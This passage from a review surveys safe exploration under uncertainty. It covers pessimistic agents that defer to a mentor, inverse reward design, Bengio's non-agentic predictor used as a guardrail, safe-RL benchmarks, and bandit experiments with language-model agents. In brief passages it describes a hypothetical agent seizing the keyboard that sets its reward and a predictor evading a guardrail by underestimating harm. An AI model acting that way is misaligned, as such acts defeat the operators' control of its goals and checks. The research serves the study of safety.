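*Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* (Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) derives such bonuses from dual control, using an approximation based on certainty equivalence instead of the exact calculation. The method models the agent's uncertainty statistically and turns that uncertainty into exploration. The paper applies it to mazes with movable barriers. If a barrier has a 1% chance of moving at each step, for example, the chance that it has moved is about 10% after ten steps and 63% after a hundred. A bonus that grows with this chance sends the agent back to check old dead ends.

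Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, needs no exploration bonus. The agent chooses each action with roughly the probability it assigns to that action being best, so it explores less as its beliefs narrow. It also takes a dangerous action with roughly the probability it assigns to that action being safe and best, which is a poor rule when a single failure is irreversible.

Neither method will give up reward just to gain information. In the earlier example, an action earned 10 under model A and lost 30 under model B, and the agent could first run a test that subtracted 1. The optimistic agent skips the test and acts, for an average of −2. The sampling agent does the same whenever it draws A, which has a probability of 70%, for an average of −1.4. The Bayes-adaptive planner runs the test and averages 6, but it has to consider every possible history. With two actions and three possible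 results for each, there are about 60 million histories over ten steps.

### Planning for the worst case

The pessimist doesn't run the test either. Testing first and acting only under A earns 9 if A is true but loses 1 if B is true, while doing nothing never loses anything. The pessimist therefore gives up an average gain of 6 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) reviews earlier worst-case methods. Heger's 1994 method guards against an action's worst possible result, even when the agent knows all the probabilities. A courier who planned this way might never leave the depot, since any trip could end in a crash. In 2003, Gaskett found experimentally that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

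Later methods, published by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005, guard only against transition probability errors that fall within a set tolerance. They assume the agent already knows all these probabilities approximately. Cohen and Hutter object that to learn them, an agent would have to observe every failure state, including those it is supposed to avoid.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic about a limited set of models and leaves exploration to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. The models can depend on the whole history, and some can contain traps.

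At each step, the agent ranks its models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a number β. It then finds the policy with the highest value in the worst of these models:

best policy = arg max over π of { min over ν in *M*ᵦ of *V*(π, ν) }

Here *M*ᵦ is the chosen set, and *V*(π, ν) is the discounted reward that policy π would earn in model ν, scaled between 0 and 1. With β = 0.95, the courier considers all three models. With β = 0.7, the paved and rough models are enough, but the worst case on the pass is still 4, so the courier stays on the road. With β = 0.4, only the paved model remains and the courier acts on the best guess.

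To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors. It calculates *X*, the value of following that mentor in that world, and compares it with *Y*, the worst-case value of its own best policy. It lets the mentor act if *X* exceeds *Y* by more than a random positive amount. For example, if this amount is uniform between 0 and 2, *X* is 0.8 and *Y* is 0.5, the agent asks with 15% probability. The agent always asks if *Y* is zero.

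Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit. The probability that the agent asks for help also goes to zero. Like asymptotic optimality, however, this standard of performance doesn't count opportunities the agent has already lost.

Protection against ruin comes from a separate theorem. Let *E* be any event that has not yet happened, such as a chemical spill. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time by an action of its own is at least

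1 − (1 − β) / (*cw*)

where *w* is the prior probability of the true world model. To define *c*, imagine a second model that is identical to the true one until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. The number *c* is the prior probability of this second model divided by *w*.

The proof relies on the true model and the second model predicting exactly the same data until *E* happens, so no observation before then can change the ratio of their probabilities. If β is high enough, the second model therefore stays in the agent's set, and any policy that causes *E* at once has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either prefers another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, lets the mentor act. Unlucky data could lower the probability of both models together, but the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/*k* of its starting value is at most 1/*k*,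 which gives the bound.

The designers don't have to describe *E* or even think of it, but the required pessimism can be extreme. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.1, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.999%, and a β of 95% guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, to give the agent a better prior. If this raised *w* to 50%, a β of 99.95% would be enough. Under a prior that favours simple models, *c* is smaller for events that are complicated to detect, so the same β protects less well against them.

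The theorem covers only first occurrences. If *E* means any spill and the mentor once causes a small one, the agent has a precedent, and the theorem no longer covers later spills, whatever their size.

### The truth assumption, timidity and computation

All these results assume that the agent's set of models contains the true world and that its set of mentor models contains the real mentor. They also assume that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum, so the agent can tell that the zero-reward model hasn't come true. A set containing every model that a computer could approximate makes the first assumption fairly harmless, but then nobody can calculate the posterior. With a smaller set, pessimism protects only against dangers that at least one model in the set represents, so a high β doesn't protect a courier who has never considered a washed-out pass.

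Pessimism doesn't always make the agent so timid that it only copies its mentor. In a simple example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns 1 while tails earns ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. For complex tasks, they argue only informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit any pattern that the evidence makes more than 99% certain. They suspect that people miss many such patterns. This is plausible for tasks with plenty of data, but it hardly applies to the courier's pass, where the gain would come from something nobody has tried.

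The paper acknowledges that the agent is computationally tractable only with very simple model sets, and suggests that better approximations to Bayesian reasoning could help. The performance results hold only in the limit, and they don't bound how many questions the agent asks or how long it takes to match the mentor.

The idea also applies to imitation. Designers can train an agent to seek reward while penalizing it for departing from a model of human behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes using a pessimistic imitator as that model. Suppose one plausible model of a person goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, while another goes left 60%, right 20% and jumps off a ledge 20%. If the two models are equally likely, an ordinary Bayesian imitator jumps 10% of the time. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest plausible probability for each action, so it goes left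 60% of the time, goes right 20%, never jumps, and asks for help the remaining 20%. It therefore avoids anything the person might never do, not only what it knows the person would never do.

### Asking for help without a posterior

An agent can also decide when to ask for help by checking how unfamiliar its situation is. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that copying an action the mentor chose in another situation reduces the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, so the action is nearly as safe when they are similar. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, and it never calculates a posterior.

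Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption isn't enough by itself. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent also needs to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and that it could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. Then its total extra risk and its rate of asking both go to zero. A low average risk would not be enough, because small risks accumulate over many steps.

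In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare their total rewards, so any damage the agent does to its own future rewards counts against it. The agent's average shortfall per step still goes to zero.

Familiarity takes little compute to calculate, but an agent acquires it slowly when situations differ in many ways. With *n* dimensions, the bound on regret over *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound after a million steps is about 32,000 for one dimension and 534,000 for ten.

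The agent is also judged only against its mentor. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier Bayesian method by Kosoy (2019) can approach the best possible reward even with an imperfect mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. This better performance depends on having a finite number of states and hypotheses, whereas Plaut's method can handle situations that never repeat exactly.

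### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent may also be uncertain about what its owner wants. It can learn a reward function and then plan as if that function were correct, which is best-guess planning about the goal. Or it can consider several possible goals and ask the owner when the difference between them matters.

Inverse reward design, a 2017 method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues build on, treats the reward that a designer wrote down as evidence about the true goal. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments where they test them:

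P(written reward | true goal) ∝ exp(true value of the resulting behaviour in the test environment)

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on pavements and lawns but never near flower beds, and the written reward has no term for flowers. If the robot takes the reward literally, it plans as though there is no penalty for driving over them. With inverse reward design, it stays uncertain about the penalty, because any penalty for crushing flowers would have produced the same behaviour in the tests.

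Uncertainty about the goal may not by itself change what the robot does. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance travelled and flowers crushed, the expected reward of a fixed plan depends only on the average weights. A robot that maximizes expected reward then chooses the same plan as it would if it were certain of the average weights. It behaves differently only if it is pessimistic or can learn more about the goal before it finishes.

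Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an assistant that books a flight for its owner, Alice. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Alice said she wanted the shortest flight, which suggests a penalty of 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour. Her past choices suggest 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. If both sets of penalties are equally likely to be right, an assistant that commits to either one picks the best flight half the time and otherwise picks one that is 64 points worse, for an average loss of 32. An assistant that averages the penalties picks the $2 flight, which is not the best under either set but reduces the average loss to 17. Asking Alice is better still if the penalty for asking is less than 17 points.

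Asking about everything in advance would be tiresome. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must learn how to paint the walls before it will bake a cake. In their 2020 work on assistance, Rohin Shah and others combine learning and acting in one policy, so the robot can start on what it already knows and ask only questions that affect its next choices. This is dual planning with the owner's preferences as the unknown, and it requires similarly heavy computation.

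The method also needs a sound belief about the goal, and combining evidence can produce a bad one. Suppose Alice's words imply a 98% chance that she wants avocado toast, 2% soup and 0.01% cake, while her habits imply the same figures with toast and cake swapped. Multiplying the two distributions and rescaling gives soup a 67% chance, although it had only 2% in each. At least one source must rest on a wrong assumption about Alice. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore look for a broader distribution that keeps both original goals and the compromises between them. A broader distribution is more likely to include the truth, but it gives the robot less guidance, so the robot asks more often or does less.

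Pessimism might also help when an agent is unsure where its reward comes from. Cohen and Hutter imagine one model in which the reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard, and another in which it is the operators' satisfaction. A Bayesian agent that values information might seize the keyboard to find out which model is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both models would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, because doing so would leave the operators dissatisfied. Cohen and Hutter present this as motivation for pessimism and don't claim to have settled the matter.

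### A predictor that doesn't act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, go further and propose "Scientist AI", a system that answers questions without pursuing goals. Its world model generates theories to explain its data, and its inference machine averages the theories' answers, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the probability of harm is too high.

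Bengio and colleagues begin with a weakness of relying on a single model. If two theories explain the data equally well, ordinary training doesn't push a network to give weight to both. A network that learns only the harmless theory will predict no danger, even if the other theory predicts certain harm. Averaging the two theories with equal weight would give a 50% risk. They also warn of "false treasures", their name for the overrated plans that search selects.

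The average risk can still be low when an unlikely theory predicts disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) therefore derives bounds on the true risk by searching for theories that are both plausible and cautious. One way is to find the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 38% and 2%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0%, 1% and 90%. The average risk is about 2%, but the search selects the third theory, which puts the risk at 90%. A guardrail that used this figure would be safer but would block many harmless actions, much like a pessimistic agent with a β above 98%.

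Exact inference is intractable here too. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate it and argue that more computing power would bring its answers closer to the correct Bayesian probabilities. Researchers have so far tried the underlying methods only on short theories in specific domains.

Critics also doubt that a predictor stays harmless once people act on its answers. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that a user could build an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defends the narrower claim that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with harmful goals of its own. Their training process never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. To get past the guardrail, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated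 way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among possible predictors. If that is true and their assumptions about training hold, they prove that training has only a small probability of producing a predictor with such a pattern.

The proof does not cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety against the Bayesian posterior instead of the real world, so it does not account for dangers that the posterior misses. The method for preparing the training data exists only as a list of requirements.

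A predictor that doesn't act can't run its own experiments. Some theories about cause and effect fit the same observations no matter how many are collected, and only an intervention can distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues propose using the predictor to design experiments, leaving people to decide when an experiment is worth the risk. This is safer but slower than letting an agent experiment freely.

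The remaining objection is that companies want agents. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio said he could have explained the non-agentic idea better and now plans to build an agent from the predictor. It would choose actions based on how likely each is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Bengio argued that the method could reuse most existing techniques and might even be more capable. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, the leading companies would have invested more in the method. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions.

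## What safe-exploration experiments have measured

Experiments on safe exploration test whether an agent can learn a task without doing more than a set amount of harm along the way. Most of them keep two scores. The reward measures how well the agent does the task, and the safety cost measures harm, such as the energy of a collision. In each episode, meaning one attempt at the task, the agent should

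maximize expected reward, subject to expected safety cost ≤ *d*

where *d* is a limit that the researchers choose. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. For *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), the essential feature of safe exploration is that every policy the agent tries during training has to be safe, not only the final one. An agent that crashes a hundred times and then drives perfectly fails this test.

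The limit usually applies to the average cost, so an agent can have serious accidents without violating the constraint. For example, if *d* is 15, a policy with a 10% chance of a crash whose cost is 100 satisfies the limit, because its expected cost is 10.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposed constrained learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. It also introduced OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks that researchers still use. In one task, a small robot has to reach a series of targets, and bumping into a vase or entering a hazard zone counts against it. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, agents that ignored the constraint earned high rewards there but violated it. *GUARD* (2023) extends Safety Gym. Another common benchmark, the Real-World RL suite, adds limits on position and speed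 to simulated tasks such as walking.

Methods from control engineering learn some of these tasks from much less data than reinforcement learning. *safe-control-gym* (2021) compared the two on the same simulated systems. One controller used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error range for every state and action. The controller needed far fewer training examples to minimize violations than a reinforcement learning agent with an added safety layer, although the two were about equally safe after training.

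*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) includes an early comparison between a best-guess planner and one that kept a safety margin. Both started with a model of a simulated quadrotor drone that overestimated the drone's weight. The best-guess planner took this model as true, so it predicted that the drone would climb only gradually at full thrust. The second planner corrected the model with a Gaussian process and kept a margin from the boundary proportional to the Gaussian process's error range. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the margin, because the second planner also had a better model.

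### Being able to get home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined safety as something closer to reversibility. An agent explores safely if, whenever someone ends the experiment, it can still return to its starting point with at least a set probability.

They showed that an average model isn't enough to check this. Suppose a rover doesn't know whether its wheels can climb out of a crater. Either every attempt will succeed or every attempt will fail, with equal probability. The average model treats each attempt as an independent 50% chance, so it gives the rover a 99.9% chance of getting out within ten attempts. The correct probability is 50%, however often the rover tries.

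Deciding whether any policy meets the standard is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan with the average model but subtract a penalty for uncertainty, which gives a lower bound on the probability of return. The bound is zero for the crater, so the rover stays out. If the rover were 99% sure it could climb out, the bound would be about 98%. In simulations that included Martian terrain, their method explored better than classical methods, which assume that an agent can recover from any mistake.

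### A safe policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a policy that is already safe but earns little reward. Designers can train such a policy in a simulator or on recorded data, with penalties that make it conservative. The agent then learns a better policy with SOOPER, a method that uses an ensemble of neural networks as its world model and measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree.

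Before each action, SOOPER adds up the safety cost so far, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the safe policy, and a penalty for uncertainty along the way. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the action.

Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already used 4. The model predicts that an action, followed by the safe policy, will add 3. If the uncertainty penalty is 2, the total is 9 and the agent goes ahead. If the penalty is 4, the total is 11 and the safe policy takes over. A best-guess planner leaves out the penalty, so its total is 7 and it goes ahead in both cases.

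SOOPER is pessimistic about safety but optimistic when it explores. While planning, it adds a bonus for uncertain states and actions. The agent needs data from them partly to show that more policies are safe. Without the bonus, the agent might settle on the best policy it can already show to be safe and never discover that a better one is safe too.

Each imagined rollout ends where the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would earn from there. This encourages the agent to find plans that earn more without needing the safe policy. When Wendl and colleagues removed this feature, the agent's costs stayed high on two tasks.

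SOOPER comes with a proof that, with high probability, it stays within the limit in every episode and its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof assumes that the fallback policy is safe and that the true dynamics lie within the model's error range.

The main experiments used five simulated tasks, including walking, driving a race car and swinging up a pole on a cart. The researchers trained each fallback policy on a system whose physical properties, such as the length of the pole, differed slightly from those of the target system, and then let the agent learn on the target system. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also has a fallback, and with CRPO and a primal-dual method, which aim to satisfy the constraint only by the end of training.

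Wendl and colleagues measured violations by the largest average cost at any point in training, not by the number of accidents. They estimated each average from 128 runs and used five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks, and on each task it earned at least as much reward as every baseline that also stayed within the limit.

SOOPER then learned to drive a real remote-controlled race car, which received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The safety cost was the car's kinetic energy in a collision, so light contact added little to it. Over five seeds, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the final reward was about twice that of the fallback policy from the simulator. SOOPER also improved safely on a fallback policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

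None of the baselines relied on the mean model alone to check safety, so these results don't measure how much harm a best-guess planner would have done.

### Too much and too little of each

SOOPER's ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, give more direct evidence. On the pole task, a larger penalty for uncertainty made the agent satisfy the constraint more reliably but slightly lowered its reward.

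The exploration bonus worked best at an intermediate size. The agent didn't expand its set of safe policies enough when the bonus was too small, and it gave up reward to gather unnecessary information when the bonus was too large, although this second problem mattered less as training went on. Both ablations used only the pole task, so the best sizes may not carry over to other systems.

The choice of fallback can also make an agent timid. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the target and compared two fallbacks. One was a policy that had learned to reach the larger target, and the other was braking. The agent with the braking fallback satisfied the constraint but learned more slowly. Agents that started from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

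### Checking a plan against several models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared their method, SBSRL, with a best-guess safety check. SBSRL draws a set of plausible models and accepts a policy only if its predicted safety cost is at least a small margin below the limit in every model. This makes it pessimistic about safety, but it uses a best guess for reward, looking for the accepted policy with the highest reward under the mean model.

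Suppose five models predict that a policy will have costs of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 20, and the limit is 10. A planner that uses the average, 9, accepts the policy, but SBSRL rejects it because the fifth model's prediction exceeds the limit. Planning with the mean of the models' predicted movements can be even worse. If half the models predict that a car will skid into the left-hand wall and half predict the right-hand wall, the mean prediction is that it will drive straight on.

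Vignola and colleagues tested both simpler checks. In small tasks, they used a best-guess check based on the mean of a Gaussian process. In larger tasks, they used a cautious check that averaged the costs predicted by five neural networks.

| Test | Simpler check | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and pole on a cart, simulated | Best-guess | Exceeded the limit in both tasks, SBSRL in neither | SBSRL near the best possible |
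| Five larger simulated tasks | Cautious | SBSRL within the limit in all 25 runs per task | About equal |
| Real race car | Cautious | Higher collision costs than SBSRL | SBSRL improved on its starting policy |

Most of these differences in violations appear only in plots, without exact numbers, so their direction is clearer than their size. In the five larger tasks, pessimism improved safety with little or no loss of reward.

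Averaging can fail this test even if the posterior is correct, because it keeps the safety cost within the limit only on average over the worlds the agent might be in. The experiment takes place in one of those worlds, where the cost can exceed the limit.

Vignola and colleagues also ran MBPO, the 2019 method with short rollouts, which adds no pessimism and uses a randomly chosen network for each step. After the same preparation on recorded data as SBSRL, MBPO violated the constraint in only some of the five larger tasks.

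SBSRL's safety guarantee requires at least one sampled model to be very close to the truth. If each sample has a 1% chance of being close enough, the agent needs about 300 samples to be 95% sure of including one. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples with Gaussian processes, and the sampling method produced no violations in their main experiments. When they redrew the models every episode in a variant of the method, the largest violations on the pole task averaged about 0.025, against a limit of 1.5.

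The theorem doesn't cover the version with neural networks. Five networks were enough to keep the agent within the limit on the pole task. Using more networks increased the margin of safety and slightly reduced the reward, as one would expect when a plan has to stay within the limit under more models.

### Exploration that switches itself off

SBSRL requires the policy to pass through states and actions whose total uncertainty reaches a set threshold, instead of using an exploration bonus. If the greedy policy, meaning the safe policy with the highest predicted reward, reaches the threshold, the agent follows it. Otherwise, it chooses the best safe policy that does. Once no safe policy can reach the threshold, the agent drops the requirement, because it has little left to learn within the safe set.

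On the pendulum task, Vignola and colleagues compared this rule with *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method that also plans optimistically about the dynamics and pessimistically about safety. ActSafe explored for three or five episodes, ignoring reward, then switched to the greedy policy. SBSRL found a near-optimal policy sooner. SBSRL's threshold made little difference in the first episode because the greedy policy was already informative, another case of accidental learning.

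The threshold still needs tuning. If it is too high, no safe policy can reach it, so the agent drops the threshold early and explores too little. If it is very low, the agent may find a better policy, but it needs more episodes to do so and can earn less in total. Unlike a dual planner, the rule also counts all uncertainty equally, whether or not it affects later decisions.

### A safety gate and a budget for probing

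*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a separate budget for exploration. The planner, Dual-gatekeeper, keeps an interval of possible values for an unknown number, such as the grip of a road. It plans its ordinary route using the midpoint of this interval as a best guess. It also plans manoeuvres that would reveal more about the number.

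The planner considers a manoeuvre only if the vehicle can complete it and then safely follow a backup plan, and if its predicted extra cost fits within the remaining budget. From these manoeuvres, it chooses the one that should narrow the interval most, with a preference for short ones. If no manoeuvre meets both conditions, it follows a backup plan that has already been checked for safety.

Naveed and colleagues tested this in simulations of a quadrotor flying three obstacle courses with unknown air drag and a race car driving on a road with unknown grip. They compared it with three other planners. One never narrowed its interval, one learned only from ordinary driving or flying, and one always added a weighted reward for information to its objective. The table shows completion times in seconds.

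| Planner | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Race lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 18.68 | 16.00 | 15.94 | 244.85 |
| Accidental learning | 10.78 | 11.76 | 11.70 | 77.10 |
| Weighted reward for information | 13.98 | 11.96 | 11.92 | 77.90 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 9.96 | 11.64 | 11.54 | 76.40 |

Most of the improvement came from learning, with or without deliberate probing. The race car that didn't learn took more than three times as long because it had to allow for a very slippery road throughout the lap. Adding deliberate probing saved about 8% of the time on the first course, but only about 1% on the other two and on the racetrack. Ordinary driving had already narrowed the interval for grip from 0.6 to about 0.003, so more accuracy could hardly help. Probing would be more useful in a task where ordinary actions reveal little, such as the one with the sensor that works only while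 the agent acts.

The gate also limited the time spent probing. On the racetrack, Dual-gatekeeper spent 10.5 seconds on informative manoeuvres and used 0.66 of its exploration budget of 8. The planner with a weighted reward spent at least 71 seconds on them. Its lap took 80.4 seconds with a weight of 0.1, 77.9 with 0.4 and 81.6 with 2. It learned the most about the road with a weight of 2, which also gave the slowest of the three laps.

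On the racetrack, the safety gate simulates each plan 1,000 times with random values for the grip and the disturbances. To test how strict the gate should be, Naveed and colleagues set the actual grip to the lowest value in the interval and compared three limits on the probability of failure. They did not test a best-guess planner without the gate.

| Permitted failure probability | Failures in 1,000 simulations | Result over eight seconds |
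|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | No violation |
| 5% | 22 | Tyre forces exceeded their limit |
| 10% | 66 | Tyre forces exceeded their limit |

One run per setting isn't enough to establish a failure rate, but the results illustrate the same problem as the rover's crater. The road's grip doesn't change between attempts, so a plan that fails only at the lowest 2% of possible grip values will fail every time if the road's grip is in that range.

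### What the agents had to know beforehand

All three methods need a safe way to behave before learning begins. SOOPER needs its fallback policy, SBSRL needs at least one policy that is safe in every model it initially considers plausible, and Dual-gatekeeper needs a backup plan. Vignola and colleagues point out that without prior knowledge, no policy can be certified as safe, which was also the problem for the agent with two identical levers.

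The starting policy can also limit what the agent finds. SBSRL's guarantee covers only policies that the agent can reach from a known safe one through a continuous series of safe changes. For example, suppose a sledge that can't brake can pass a tree on either side. Gradually shifting its route from one side to the other would at some point send it into the tree, so an agent that starts on the left might stay there forever, even if the right is faster.

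An agent's safety may also depend on earlier data whose collection caused harm. In Vignola and colleagues' larger simulated tasks, the agents first learned from recordings of a potentially unsafe policy, and the results include only the harm that occurred afterwards. The recordings for the real car came from a safe but mediocre driving policy.

The guarantees depend on error ranges that contain the truth, and ensembles of neural networks don't ensure this. SOOPER stayed within the limit when Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. This is good evidence that it is robust to noise, but weaker evidence about errors that all the networks share, such as those Khan and Šiljak found on a slippery floor. Dual-gatekeeper avoids neural networks, but the designer must know the form of the dynamics and a bound on the disturbances.

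Someone also has to specify the safety cost. Keeping it separate from the reward prevents the agent from accepting collisions to go faster, but it doesn't prevent harms that the safety cost leaves out. For example, a limit on collision energy would not stop the delivery robot from driving over flower beds.

The learning experiments with SOOPER and SBSRL consist of separate episodes. Someone has to put the real car back at the start each time, so a collision in one episode doesn't reduce what the car can do in the next. Both groups say learning without resets is an unsolved problem. The number of real trials is also small. Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL on the car for 225 episodes, 75 with each of three seeds. Even if all of them had stayed within the limit, the true rate of violations could still be about 1.3% per episode. At that rate, an agent would have a 95% chance of at least one violation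 in the next 225 episodes, which matters far more if the effects of the first violation can't be undone.

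## Language-model agents: exploring too little and committing too early

A language-model agent reads a request, calls a tool such as a file editor or a booking system, reads the result and chooses its next call. If it deletes a database or pays the wrong person, there is no reset like the one the researchers used for the race car.

When such an agent cancels a booking before looking for a replacement, it acts as a best-guess planner would. This doesn't show that it contains an explicit world model, or that it plans at all, and the proof by Richens and colleagues doesn't settle the question. The agent may also have misread its instructions, or its training may have rewarded finishing tasks. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) favour the training explanation, arguing that human raters prefer confident answers that complete the task and that benchmarks often check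 only the final result. In one database benchmark, an agent that correctly guesses a record number scores the same as one that looks it up.

Experiments can partly separate these explanations. A researcher can keep the request fixed and change only what the tools show. An agent with a fixed habit of finishing should complete the task whatever it sees, while a best-guess planner should change course when the evidence changes its most probable model. The researcher can also ask the agent separately what it believes. If it reports a doubt but acts anyway, it hasn't simply missed the problem. Rewording the instructions tests whether the agent misunderstood them. Supplying part of the calculation, or more time to reason, tests whether the agent had trouble working out what to do. These tests can provide evidence against an explanation, but they don't measure what happens inside the network, so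 they can't establish that an agent plans with a single model.

### Two peers and fifty rounds

The simplest test of exploration is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and sees a result only for the option it chose. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a language model delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers over 50 rounds. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%. Before each choice, the model received a prompt with each peer's record so far and a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

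A planner that always picks the peer with the better record can fail this test permanently, which is the simplest form of incomplete learning. If it tries each peer once, there is a 20% chance that A fails and B succeeds. A's observed success rate then stays at zero while B's stays above zero, so the planner never returns to A.

A standard remedy is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, which adds a bonus to each peer's success rate:

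score = success rate + √(log *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the round and *n* is the number of times the agent has tried that peer. At round 50, the bonus is about 2.0 for a peer tried once and 0.28 for one tried 49 times, so an agent following the rule retries a neglected peer long before then.

Choi and colleagues ran three models, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, 30 times each. In most runs, the model settled on one peer within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one, and gave it nearly all the questions. UCB usually ended up favouring the better peer.

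A wrong final choice is weak evidence of poor exploration in this setting. Even 25 trials of each peer would leave a standard error of about 14 percentage points in the estimated difference between their success rates, larger than the true difference of 10. No method could reliably find the better peer in 50 rounds, and always choosing the worse one gives only five fewer correct answers on average. Qwen's behavior with more unequal peers is stronger evidence, because it still often gave almost every question to A when A succeeded 10% of the time and B 50%. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models, but it also often settled on one peer.

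A further experiment used peers with success rates of 60% and 40% to test why Qwen failed. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen mostly chose the worse peer during the last ten rounds in 50% of runs, no better than chance. Adding the UCB formula to the prompt reduced this share to 23.3%. When a calculator supplied the scores and Qwen only had to choose, the share fell to zero and regret fell to about half its original level. Qwen could therefore act on an exploration score, but it seldom produced one unprompted and made mistakes when it had to calculate one. A preference for finishing tasks doesn't explain this pattern well, although the experiment covers only one small model.

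### Training that makes an agent greedier

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to do better on bandits without making it explore reliably. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models with three and seven billion parameters on problems with five options. Some versions earned rewards based on the options they chose, while others earned a reward whenever they made the same choice as UCB. The table gives results for the larger model over 64 test episodes of 300 steps. An agent has abandoned the best option if it never chooses that option again after step 50.

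| Agent | Steps on the best option | Episodes where it abandoned the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on the options' rewards | 79.8% | 1.6% |
| Trained to match UCB | 85.7% | 7.8% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 3.1% |
| Always the best record so far | 71.7% | 25.0% |

The model trained to match UCB chose the best option more often than UCB did. It also permanently abandoned that option in more episodes, five against UCB's two, though these counts are small. The untrained model never abandoned the best option, but only because it kept trying inferior ones, and it earned much less reward.

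The cause may be a formula that the trained model mentioned in its written reasoning in 98% of cases. The formula resembles UCB but replaces the total number of steps with the number of times the agent has tried that option. With the weight of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used, the true UCB bonus for an option tried four times rises from 0.49 at step 50 to 0.60 at step 300. In the model's version, the bonus stays at 0.32 until the agent tries the option again, so the agent can permanently abandon an option after a bad start.

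The reward for matching UCB encouraged this. Late in an episode, UCB itself nearly always picks the option with the best record, so a model can get most of the reward by doing the same and skipping the exploration. The harm barely shows in average regret because, as in Norman's simulations of the best guess, the average can be good despite a few bad runs.

### More randomness without more exploration

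Raising a language model's temperature setting makes its output more random by giving less likely words a better chance. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested whether this makes models explore. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 each played 200 games of 100 rounds at four settings, with temperatures from 0 to 2. In each round, the models chose between two planets that might hold gold.

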